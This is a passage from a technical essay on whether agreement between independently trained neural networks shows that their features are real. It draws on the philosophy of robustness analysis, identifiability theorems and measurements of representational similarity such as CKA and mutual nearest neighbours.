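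p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Errors at rates of 10% and 5% would coincide on 0.5% of false claims if they were independent, and on 5% if they overlapped fully. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers (0.28 against 0.25). Reading the activations therefore made the judgments more accurate but not more independent.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested pairing models from different families. With one kind of probe, this reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit was so small because two inaccurate probes will often accept the same false claim even if their errors are independent, as the first term of the formula shows. The formula also applies to recurring features, although these differ from a probe's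 classification of a claim. Choosing more varied models lowers ρ but does nothing about artefacts that are common enough to appear in both models by chance.

### The older debate about scientific models

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what agreement between models can show. The models they discuss are mostly sets of equations, and checking whether a result holds across several of them is called robustness analysis. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) gave the classic argument for it, that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model of a population contains false simplifications, so a biologist can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a simplification. To find out, the biologist can build several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to the same result,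 it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

His main example is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions. Three models supported this claim. The first allowed only a few distinct environments, the second allowed a continuous range, and both ignored genetics. The third included a gene with two variants.

Levins also gave an example where agreement misleads. A simple growth equation and a much more elaborate system with many predators and prey both imply that populations able to grow faster have a smaller average size. They agree because both contain the same unintended assumption, that a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it exceeds its limit. Adding outside predators to the simple equation can reverse the result.

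Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, made the argument in terms of probability. If each of m methods fails with probability p and the failures are independent, all m fail together with probability pᵐ. Twelve methods that each fail half the time would then all fail together only once in 4,096 times. But the failures may not be independent, in which case the robustness is illusory.

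Wimsatt's case study concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Twelve mathematical models suggested that it is rarely important. The biologist M. J. Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection was strong enough to overpower opposing selection on individuals. Wade identified five unrealistic assumptions, common among the models, that worked against group selection. Every model used at least three of them, and five models used all five. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so a shared wish to find it unimportant doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames common habits of thought, such as treating a group as a mere collection of individuals, and competing laboratories can share habits too.

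Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, raised a more basic objection. If at least one model in a set is true, anything they all imply is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove the result. Orzack and Sober charged Levins with proposing a nonempirical form of confirmation, in which comparing models replaces observing the world.

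Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that models are partly true and partly false. Let C be the core that all the models share and V₁, V₂, … the parts that vary. If C implies a result when combined with each admissible Vᵢ, then C alone implies it. Scientists use observation to choose the core and to test its predictions. Lehtinen defends a similarly modest view, arguing that agreement can strengthen the indirect links between a result and the evidence without making the result highly probable.

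The charge of nonempirical confirmation is weaker against neural networks because they are trained on data. A feature in a network is therefore some evidence about the world, whereas a theorem tells us only what follows from its assumptions. But networks trained on the same data share the same evidence, so finding a feature in a hundred of them provides no more evidence about the world than finding it in one.

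Levins's reply carries over better, but it also shows a limit of the proposal. If a feature appears across architectures, objectives and seeds, it probably depends on the core that all the models share. Simon and colleagues similarly suggest that behaviour common to many networks should depend mainly on what those networks have in common. In population biology, this core is the hypothesis the biologist wants to examine, whereas in a set of neural networks it includes the structure of the world, the selection of the data and perhaps the training method. Agreement doesn't show which of these the feature depends on.

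### Diversity that eliminates a rival

Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that scientists use agreement to eliminate rival explanations, which doesn't require independent experiments. Much of this debate instead treats independence as the ideal, so models that share anything look like poor evidence. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected something peculiar to that plant, so he tried the pollen of others. To test whether the cause was the sexual drive of pollen or a vital force in living matter, he tried inorganic material, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The motion persisted every time. These experiments were far from independent, since they used much the same equipment and procedure, but they were persuasive because each one eliminated a particular rival explanation. The surviving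 explanation was that the fluid itself is in constant internal motion.

On Schupbach's account, a new observation adds useful diversity if the favoured hypothesis H strongly predicts the result and a rival H′ strongly predicts its absence. Let E stand for the earlier results, Rₙ for the new one and C for a catch-all that covers every other explanation. If H and H′ can't both be true, seeing Rₙ multiplies the probability of H by approximately

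[P(H)P(E|H) + P(H′)P(E|H′) + P(C)P(E|C)] / [P(H)P(E|H) + P(C)P(E and Rₙ|C)].

The rival's term appears in the numerator but not in the denominator, so H gains most when the eliminated rival was plausible and fitted the earlier results well.

This means the proposal depends on finding the right model rather than on counting models. In the example with invented numbers, the probability was 0.587 after three recurrences. If the shared cause is a dataset in which cows always stand on grass, a researcher could train a fourth model on photographs of cows in many settings. In this example, real features would still recur in that model with probability 0.8, but artefacts of the old dataset would now recur with probability 0.1.

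| Fourth model | If the feature recurs | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old dataset | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Trained on a dataset without the shared cause | 0.92 | 0.24 |

One model trained on well-chosen new data provides useful evidence whether or not it shares the feature, but another model trained on the old data provides almost none. The new model can have the same architecture, objective and seed as the first, and keeping these the same makes it easier to explain why a feature is missing. If a feature from an image classifier is missing from a language model, the cause could be the data, the architecture, the objective or the medium, but if it is missing from a second classifier whose training images differ only in where the cows stand, the cause is probably the data.

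The same reasoning applies to measuring tools. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, the mesosome. Schupbach recounts that scientists identified it as an artefact when they found that its presence depended on how they prepared the sample. More micrographs of samples prepared the old way would still have shown mesosomes. Similarly, someone who finds the same feature in ten networks with one kind of sparse autoencoder might learn more by trying another tool on one network than by adding an eleventh network.

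*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) questions how far Schupbach's account extends to agreement between models. One difficulty with trained networks is that a researcher can rarely remove a single cause as cleanly as Brown did when he replaced pollen with stone. A new dataset may introduce new shortcuts, and it may also lack the examples a network needs to learn a real feature. In that case, the feature's absence from the network is weak evidence about whether it is real.

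The catch-all category of causes nobody has thought of sets a more fundamental limit. Suppose that a sixth of the shared artefacts, or 5% of all artefacts, come from a cause that is also present in the new photographs, such as photographers' preference for showing animals from the side. Recurrence in the fourth model then raises the probability only to 0.84, and more datasets with the same bias can never raise it above 0.90. To raise it further, researchers would need a model that is also free of that bias, and they are unlikely to train one until someone has thought of the bias.

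## Is there a theorem that links agreement to real structure?

A theorem might rule out even biases that nobody has thought of. If it showed that, under conditions researchers can check, only real structure makes models agree, they would not have to eliminate rival explanations one by one. No such theorem exists for independently trained networks. Several related results exist, but their assumptions exclude much of what makes the proposal difficult.

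### What two views of a scene have in common

Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover the variables behind raw data such as pixels. It assumes that an unknown function produces the data from latent variables, which nobody observes directly, and it tries to undo that function. The data alone don't determine the answer, so every method needs extra information, such as experiments or several views of the same scene. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) showed that 30 existing guarantees that latent variables can be recovered follow from a single theorem.

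Suppose that two people photograph the same field at the same moment from different spots. The size of the cow and the height of the grass are the same for both, while the camera angle and the exposure differ. An encoder, which is a network that turns a photograph into a short list of numbers, processes each picture. The theorem requires two things of some chosen part of that list:

- Invariance: the chosen numbers are the same for both photographs.
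- Sufficiency: the chosen numbers keep all the information about the shared variables.

If both hold, the chosen numbers equal h(z), where z stands for the shared variables and h is a smooth function with a smooth inverse. The numbers then contain all the information about the shared variables and no information about anything else, which is called block-identifiability.

The proof is short. If the numbers from the first photograph depended on its camera angle, moving that camera would change them but not the numbers from the second photograph, and the two sets would no longer match. So only the shared variables can influence the numbers. The function h must also be reversible, because an encoder that gave two different fields the same numbers would lose information, which sufficiency rules out.

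Within the block, however, h can mix the variables freely. One encoder might output the cow's size plus the height of the grass, and the cow's size minus the height of the grass. Both variables can be recovered from these two numbers, but neither number tracks a single variable, and another encoder might mix them differently. The agreement test is about single features, so recovering the block is not enough. Further invariances, such as those given by pairs of photographs that show the same cow in different fields, can split the block. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for language models: if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs of texts used for training, the method can't recover either of them separately.

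The theorem guarantees nothing about variables outside the block. Yao and colleagues give an example with one shared variable z₁ and one unshared variable z₂. An encoder that outputs z₂ − z₁ instead of z₂ can reproduce the data just as well, so we can't tell from the data which is the true variable. z₂ is still real, just as the camera angle helped produce the photograph as much as the cow did.

Yao and colleagues also found that the invariance doesn't have to be causal. They simulated three variables in a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, and replaced z₂ with fresh values while z₃ kept responding to the old ones. A real intervention on z₂ would also affect z₃, so this makes no sense as an experiment on a causal system. But it leaves the distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged, which is all the method requires. The part of the encoding that they held invariant explained about 86% of the variation in z₁ and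 87% in z₃, but only 7% in z₂. Learning which variable causes which is a separate problem that usually does require causal assumptions.

A known invariance can be useful in practice. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier to detect grooming in videos of ants, so that they could estimate a chemical's effect on grooming. With ordinary training, the bias in the estimate was as large as the effect. When they also penalised differences in the classifier's error between videos, the bias fell to about 20% of the effect. A much heavier penalty reduced sufficiency, which made the classifier less accurate.

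Part of the theorem also applies to features that researchers compare after training, because features whose values match exactly can depend only on shared variables, however the match came about. If a feature in a vision model exactly matched a feature in a language model on every photograph and its caption, it could depend only on what photographs and captions share. But a match between two vision models that receive the same photograph doesn't rule out any variables, because the models share every variable behind the photograph.

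Even with photographs and captions, the theorem relies on conditions that real data may not meet. It assumes that each variable can vary at least a little while the others stay fixed, so it does not apply if the cow fully determines the grass. If cows merely tend to stand on grass, a grass feature in images and a cow feature in captions would match on most pairs, but the theorem covers only exact matches. Yao and colleagues suggest that similar representations in separately trained models may come from training objectives that respect some unknown symmetry. They leave a formal account of foundation models (large general-purpose networks) to future research.

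### Variables that another agent must also have

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a situation closer to a comparison of trained models. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables. Whether Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's depends on two conditions.

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ, meaning that once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. A latent Λ′ is redundant if either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it.

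The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Once the value of the mediator Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of the redundant latent Λ′ computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But these two values are always equal, and independent quantities can only always be equal if they are constant. So the value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

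Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias is an exact mediator. Let Λ′ be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines Λ′, and the second usually predicts it correctly, because the same side tends to come up more often in both.

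The second batch is a poor predictor of which side won the first only if the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of possible coins have a bias that close to one half. For those coins, there is about one bit of uncertainty about which side won the first batch. The average uncertainty is therefore about 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem's general bound is twice this figure, so someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

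The winning side doesn't determine the bias. Heads would probably win whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time, so the details of the first batch would still help predict the second. The winning side is therefore nearly redundant but doesn't mediate. The bias comes close to meeting both conditions, since either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

A natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell define it, is both a mediator and redundant. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's latents are both mediators. Alice can then be certain that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" follows from the central theorem. The "only if" holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because it trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent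 must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

This is probably the strongest theoretical support for expecting different models to share variables, because it places no restrictions on how the agents learn or compute. But it assumes that the agents make identical predictions about the observables, and its error bounds allow only mediation and redundancy to be approximate, not this agreement. Many pairs of observables also have no natural latent. Alice's variable can be any function of Bob's latent, however complicated, so a network in Bob's position might have no single direction that corresponds to Alice's variable.

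A natural latent need not be a cause of the property we care about. Suppose that a camera gives each photograph a warm or cool colour cast at random. Every patch of the photograph reveals the cast, so the cast is redundant, and any latent that mediates between the patches must contain it. If the patches have nothing else in common, the cast is also a natural latent. It is a real variable in one sense, because it causes the pixel values, but it isn't a property of the scene and has no effect on whether the animal in the photograph is a cow. The theorem guarantees agreement on this camera artefact just as it would on a property of the animal.

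A natural latent doesn't have to be a common cause of the observables. Suppose someone makes collages by placing two unrelated photographs side by side, then throws away every collage whose halves have different color casts. In the remaining collages, either half is enough to identify the color cast, and the halves are independent once the cast is known. The cast is therefore a natural latent, even though the halves match only because of the selection and whatever tinted the left half had no influence on the right.

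If warm and cool casts are equally common, these collages have exactly the same statistics as collages tinted as a whole with a single filter. Mediation and redundancy depend only on those statistics, so they can't show which way the collages were made. An experiment could, because changing the filter would change both halves, while changing the left-hand camera would change only the left half.

### What robustness requires

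An agent that copes with interventions must know more than the statistics of observational data. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a precise version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. In their setting, an agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone then shifts the environment by fixing a variable at some value, by changing it according to a rule such as "add two", or by choosing at random among several such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. Its regret is the best achievable expected utility minus its own expected utility.

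The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't influence the environmental variables that affect the utility, and that no single policy is best in every environment. For almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions under all these shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered probabilities have errors roughly proportional to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

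The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind, as an invented example can show. An agent decides whether to rent an extra cart before the harvest. The cart earns 1 if the harvest is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Let p be the probability of a good harvest if someone turns the irrigation on. Now consider a lottery in which someone turns the irrigation on with probability q and ruins the harvest with probability 1 − q. The average profit from renting is

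q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1,

so renting becomes the better choice once q exceeds 1/(2p). If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. Suppose that in a second lottery, where someone turns the irrigation off instead of on, the agent switches at q = 0.833. The probability of a good harvest without irrigation must then be 0.6. An observer who knows the utility and sees only the agent's decisions can therefore work out how much irrigation helps. The full proof repeats this for other variables, working backwards from those that affect the utility directly.

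Two agents that are both this robust in the same environment must have learned nearly the same causal model, so robustness implies a kind of agreement. But the proposal depends on the converse, that agreement implies robustness. The theorem doesn't establish this, and classifiers that all rely on grass are a counterexample, because they agree without being robust.

The premise is also very demanding because it covers interventions on every variable in the environment. An agent trained on passive data can rarely satisfy it. Richens and Everitt point out that, without further assumptions, the joint distribution of features and labels doesn't determine which causes which, so an agent that has learned only this distribution can't adapt to every shift in either. The shifts they consider also exclude new selection biases, which are a major source of shared artefacts.

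Even when the theorem applies, the causal model is derived from the agent's behaviour, not from any feature inside it. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. An enormous table listing the right decision for every shift would also meet the conditions, although no entry in it would represent the effect of irrigation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this approach to agents that pursue many goals, and its algorithm also recovers the world model from the policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same behavioural definition of an agent, as a map from interventions to policies.

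Richens and Everitt expected their result to also hold when decisions affect the environment. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes this extension. The extension makes the theorem relevant to more agents, but it doesn't make agreement between models evidence of robustness.

### Co-occurrence and the direction of causes

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument about convergence itself. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each kind of data records these events without loss, so every event has exactly one image and one text, and every image or text belongs to exactly one event. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from randomly matched pairs. It assigns each observation a vector and uses the dot product of two vectors to score how likely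 the two observations are to have occurred close together.

With enough data and a smooth enough world, the best dot product equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The numerator is the probability that a and b occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. The PMI is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and zero if they are independent. Images and texts correspond one-to-one to the same events, so the probabilities are the same for both, and an image learner and a text learner converge on the same PMI values. To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues compared representations of colour derived from co-occurrence in images with those of language models, and both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

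This is a real proof of convergence, but it is convergence on a statistic that has no causal direction. Suppose that 10% of scenes contain a cow, 20% contain grass and 8% contain both. Independence would put both in only 2% of scenes, so the PMI is log 4, or 2 bits. At least two causal stories fit these numbers:

| | Grass attracts cows | Farmers sow grass where they keep cows |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Grass, in 20% of scenes | A cow, in 10% of scenes |
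| What follows | A cow in 40% of scenes with grass and 2.5% of those without | Grass in 80% of scenes with a cow and 13.3% of those without |
| Scenes with both | 8% | 8% |
| PMI of cow and grass | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Scenes with a cow if someone removes all the grass | 2.5% | 10% |

Each combination of cow and grass is as common in one story as in the other, so an ideal contrastive learner would learn the same dot products from both. The stories differ only in the last row, which describes an intervention. PMI can't distinguish them because swapping a and b leaves its formula unchanged. Huh and colleagues also count two events as co-occurring regardless of which came first, so the order in time is lost too.

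*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) criticises the platonic representation hypothesis because the same correlations can arise when X causes Y, when Y causes X or when something else causes both, and these cases differ in what happens when someone changes X. This criticism doesn't rule out a different kind of convergence in models trained with interventions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical worry that, without a stronger account of what gives a representation its content, someone applying the hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation.

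The convergence doesn't extend to individual features either. Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two learners can agree on every PMI value and still have no matching neurons or directions. Another gap, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge, is that real observations aren't one-to-one. Captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and it is hard to imagine a photograph conveying "I believe in the freedom of speech".

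*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls for a formal framework with reliable algorithms for finding platonic representations. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory for networks that predict the next word, using artificial languages instead of a one-to-one world. Each sentence comes from a tree whose top symbol expands into further symbols until words appear at the bottom. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols below, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree.

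The best possible predictor infers the hidden symbols from the bottom up and then works back down to the next word. Its middle steps contain the symbols that both languages share. Doshi and colleagues found the same pattern in trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models. The representations of a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, even when they came from two networks that had each learned only one of the languages.

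Similarity here means that sentences that are neighbours in one representation tend to be neighbours in the other. Doshi and colleagues distinguish this from alignment, where the same direction carries the same information in both languages. In their experiments, alignment appeared only when enough of the training sentences mixed the two languages. A search for matching directions could therefore miss structure that two networks share.

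The theory explains how shared structure produces agreement, but it doesn't show that agreement requires causal structure. Doshi and colleagues built the common rules into their languages before training any network, and the networks could have agreed just as well on an accidental association among those rules.

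## How much do differently trained models agree?

Most theorems about shared variables assume exact agreement, but real networks never agree exactly. Researchers therefore measure how similar two networks' activations are over a set of inputs. Scores range from near-perfect agreement to almost none, sometimes for the same kinds of model, because they depend on the measure, the data and how chance agreement is defined.

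### Two ways to compare whole representations

Two networks' activations can't be compared neuron by neuron, because their neurons are in no matching order and the layers may differ in size, with 768 neurons in one and 4,096 in the other. The standard measures instead compare relations among inputs. A researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other.

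Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average activation vector and fills a table with the dot product of every pair of inputs. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the entries for inputs i and j in the two tables, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating either space or rescaling it uniformly changes nothing.

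Large dot products dominate these sums, so CKA depends mainly on the few directions in which the activations vary most. Suppose one network represents two independent properties, an animal's size (variance 1) and the height of the grass (variance 0.1), and a second network represents only the animal's size. Their CKA is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995, even though the second network lacks one of the two features.

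Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each input, the researcher finds the k most similar inputs in each network and counts the overlap. For example, suppose k = 3 and the input is a photograph of a cow on a beach. In the vision model, the nearest photographs show a cow in a meadow, a horse on a beach and a dog on a beach. In the language model, which receives only captions, the nearest are the cow in the meadow, a cow in a barn and the horse on the beach. Two of the three neighbours match, so this photograph scores 2/3. If two other photographs score 1/3 and 0, the average for the three is 1/3. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs. The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, their order, or how the remaining inputs are arranged.

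Neither measure shows that two networks share any single feature, because both ignore rotations, and a rotation can leave the networks with no matching neurons. A CKA of 1 would mean that every direction in one space has a counterpart in the other, including directions that represent artefacts. When CKA is below 1, any given feature may be missing, like the grass in the example.

### The first measurements across modalities

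To test the platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia. They gave the photographs to vision transformers and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the vision models had learned to classify photographs, some to fill in hidden patches, and some (the DINOv2 family) to represent images without labels. Of the vision models, only the CLIP models had learned from captions. Huh and colleagues counted mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

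Language models that were better at predicting text also aligned better with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the alignment score reached only 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. For a single pair of unrelated layers, about 0.1 of the ten would be expected to match. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

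Their early attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even within one modality, so the choice to compare neighbours instead turned out to be important. They preferred neighbours partly because CKA also compares exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter.

### What counts as chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger models can get higher similarity scores without sharing anything more. One reason is that wider activations raise the CKA expected by chance. If two networks produce pure noise, equally variable in all d directions, their average CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for activations of 1,024 numbers and 0.8 for activations of 4,096. Real activations vary less evenly, which reduces the inflation, but the inflation still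 grows with width. Mutual nearest neighbours largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on n and the number of neighbours, k.

Depth inflates both measures. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so reporting the best pair gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

To correct the scores, Gröger and colleagues propose shuffling one network's inputs, so that each photograph is paired with a random caption, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles give a distribution of chance scores. The threshold τ is the score that only about 5% of them exceed. If the original score s is below τ, the calibrated score is zero. Otherwise, it is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). With a threshold of 0.5, an original score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

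Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the families that Huh and colleagues used, with the same kind of data. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and the scores no longer rose systematically with scale. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Huh and colleagues' main result therefore held, because it relied on this measure. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other. Even among close neighbours, the models did not agree on the distances.

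Calibrating by shuffling removes from the score only agreement that is unrelated to the inputs. It doesn't correct for spurious correlations, which are the concern in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. If cows stand on grass in both the photographs and the captions, shuffling destroys the agreement that results from this correlation, so the calibrated score counts that agreement as genuine.

Untrained networks provide a stricter baseline. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864 on 800 reasoning problems, compared with 0.612 for the 14 trained models. Width can't fully explain this, since untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 compared with 0.435, with k = 5). More likely, even a random network gives similar activations to similar texts, so two random networks share much of the same arrangement, and shuffling wouldn't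 remove this agreement either.

I would be more cautious than the paper in concluding that training drives models apart, because the result depends on the layer. In the same study, the middle layers of trained models had a CKA of 0.944, higher than that of untrained models. The comparison does show that a high score can arise without any learned features, so a score for trained models needs to be compared with one for untrained models.

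### Coarse and fine agreement

The neighbour result was measured on 1,024 photographs. In a collection that small, a photograph of a car may have no other car nearby, and a lorry may be its nearest neighbour in both models only because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more candidates. With k = 10, the score for DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million.

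Finding the same ten neighbours among millions is harder than finding them among a thousand, but pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The cross-modal score stayed stable when k grew with the collection to always cover the nearest 1%. Vision and language models thus agree on broad neighbourhoods but rarely on the closest matches within them. At 1 million pairs, stronger language models had no advantage with k = 10 but did have one when k covered the nearest 1%.

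Gröger and colleagues' "local" neighbourhoods were ten items out of 1,024, again about 1%, which Koepke and colleagues regard as coarse structure. The two groups disagree about whether the nearest 1% of a small collection should be called local, not about the measurements.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different part of the comparison. CKA is global and compares distances, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and doesn't, so comparing the two measures can't show which difference matters. The paper adds a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

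On the same 204 pairs, calibrated agreement generally rose with model size for the trees as well as for the neighbours. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂|/t), where D₁ and D₂ are its normalised lengths in the two models and a smaller t is stricter. A 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39 at t = 0.1 and to almost nothing at t = 0.01. The calibrated scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees at t = 0.1, and to about 6% for both at t = 0.01. The fall is unsurprising, because stricter weights can only lower the raw scores. The advantage of larger models also faded, which is more informative.

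This is good evidence that the models agree on relations more than on distances, but the evidence that they agree globally is less convincing. A minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree score therefore reflects a lot of local agreement, which may be why its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. You et al. also used the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so their result doesn't address the objection about small collections.

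*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes an explanation for why models can agree on which inputs are close together but not on the exact distances. Suppose that each input has a short list of attributes, such as "cow" and "outdoors", and that every model represents the input as a weighted sum of attribute directions. If the models share the lists but not the weights, inputs with many attributes in common will be close together in every model, while the exact distances will vary. As evidence, the paper reports that the outputs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often align better across modalities than the activations they come from. But this comparison covers the whole set of SAE features at once, so it can show good agreement even if the individual features don't match.

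*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the set of alignment criteria they satisfy, instead of by one score. That seems right to me, because a claim that two models have converged is incomplete unless it specifies the relation between them, the tolerance and the set of inputs.

### Information that only one modality has

Captions leave out much of what photographs show, so some disagreement between modalities is inevitable. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) studied this with artificial data in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*. Their two modalities shared some properties, and each also had some of its own. The label depended on a fixed number of properties, and the researchers varied how many of those appeared in only one modality.

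As the share of private information grew, the maximum alignment between separately trained networks fell. Making the networks larger increased alignment when the second modality contained the same information in scrambled form, because a deeper network could undo the scrambling. It helped much less when the information was private. Deeper networks were still more accurate in that case, but greater accuracy no longer came with greater alignment.

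Real datasets showed the same contrast. For images of digits paired with recordings of someone saying them, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was at least 0.94. For a dataset about recognising emotions from video, sound and text, it was between −0.37 and −0.15. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also deleted letters from the Wikipedia captions and replaced pixels with noise, which lowered the maximum alignment. This test is less direct because it destroys shared information without adding private information.

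Missing information in the captions seems to be only part of the problem. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raise alignment, and Koepke and colleagues later generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Alignment with the vision models improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. It remained well below the level that two vision models reach with each other.

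Models agree less across modalities than vision models agree with each other, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. CKA between modalities reached 83–92% of the level between vision models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances, reached only 51–58%. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, cross-modal RSA was 0.75, but it fell to 0.55 when they included all the others. Those three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, which explains why CKA showed a much smaller gap.

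Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently. In one of their figures, however, cross-modal RSA within single ImageNet categories reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, a smaller shortfall than for the full set of photographs. The models therefore share some fine structure, at least when the captions are detailed. The experiment also can't rule out that even a 500-word caption omits something that affects a vision model's representations.

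### Architecture, objective and modality

Language models of different designs agree well beyond chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared 207 pairs of models from different families, using a chance-corrected version of CKA, a similarity measure. For 1,456 common words, the late-layer activations scored 0.76. The paper also computed the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce each word. The arrangement of these directions scored 0.78. The score was 0.002 after shuffling the words, and 0.57 when the layers had random weights but each model kept its trained output vectors. After removing what simple word co-occurrence statistics could predict, the score was still 0.72.

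Training raised agreement here but lowered it in *Convergence Without Understanding*. The two studies differ in nearly everything that affects the score. This one compared directions for single words, using corrected CKA and a partly random baseline, while *Convergence Without Understanding* compared activations for whole reasoning problems, using uncorrected CKA and fully random models. The inputs probably matter a great deal, especially for late layers. On the reasoning problems, CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. Agreement was also higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse, so a high score is not a sign that the models have understood something correctly.

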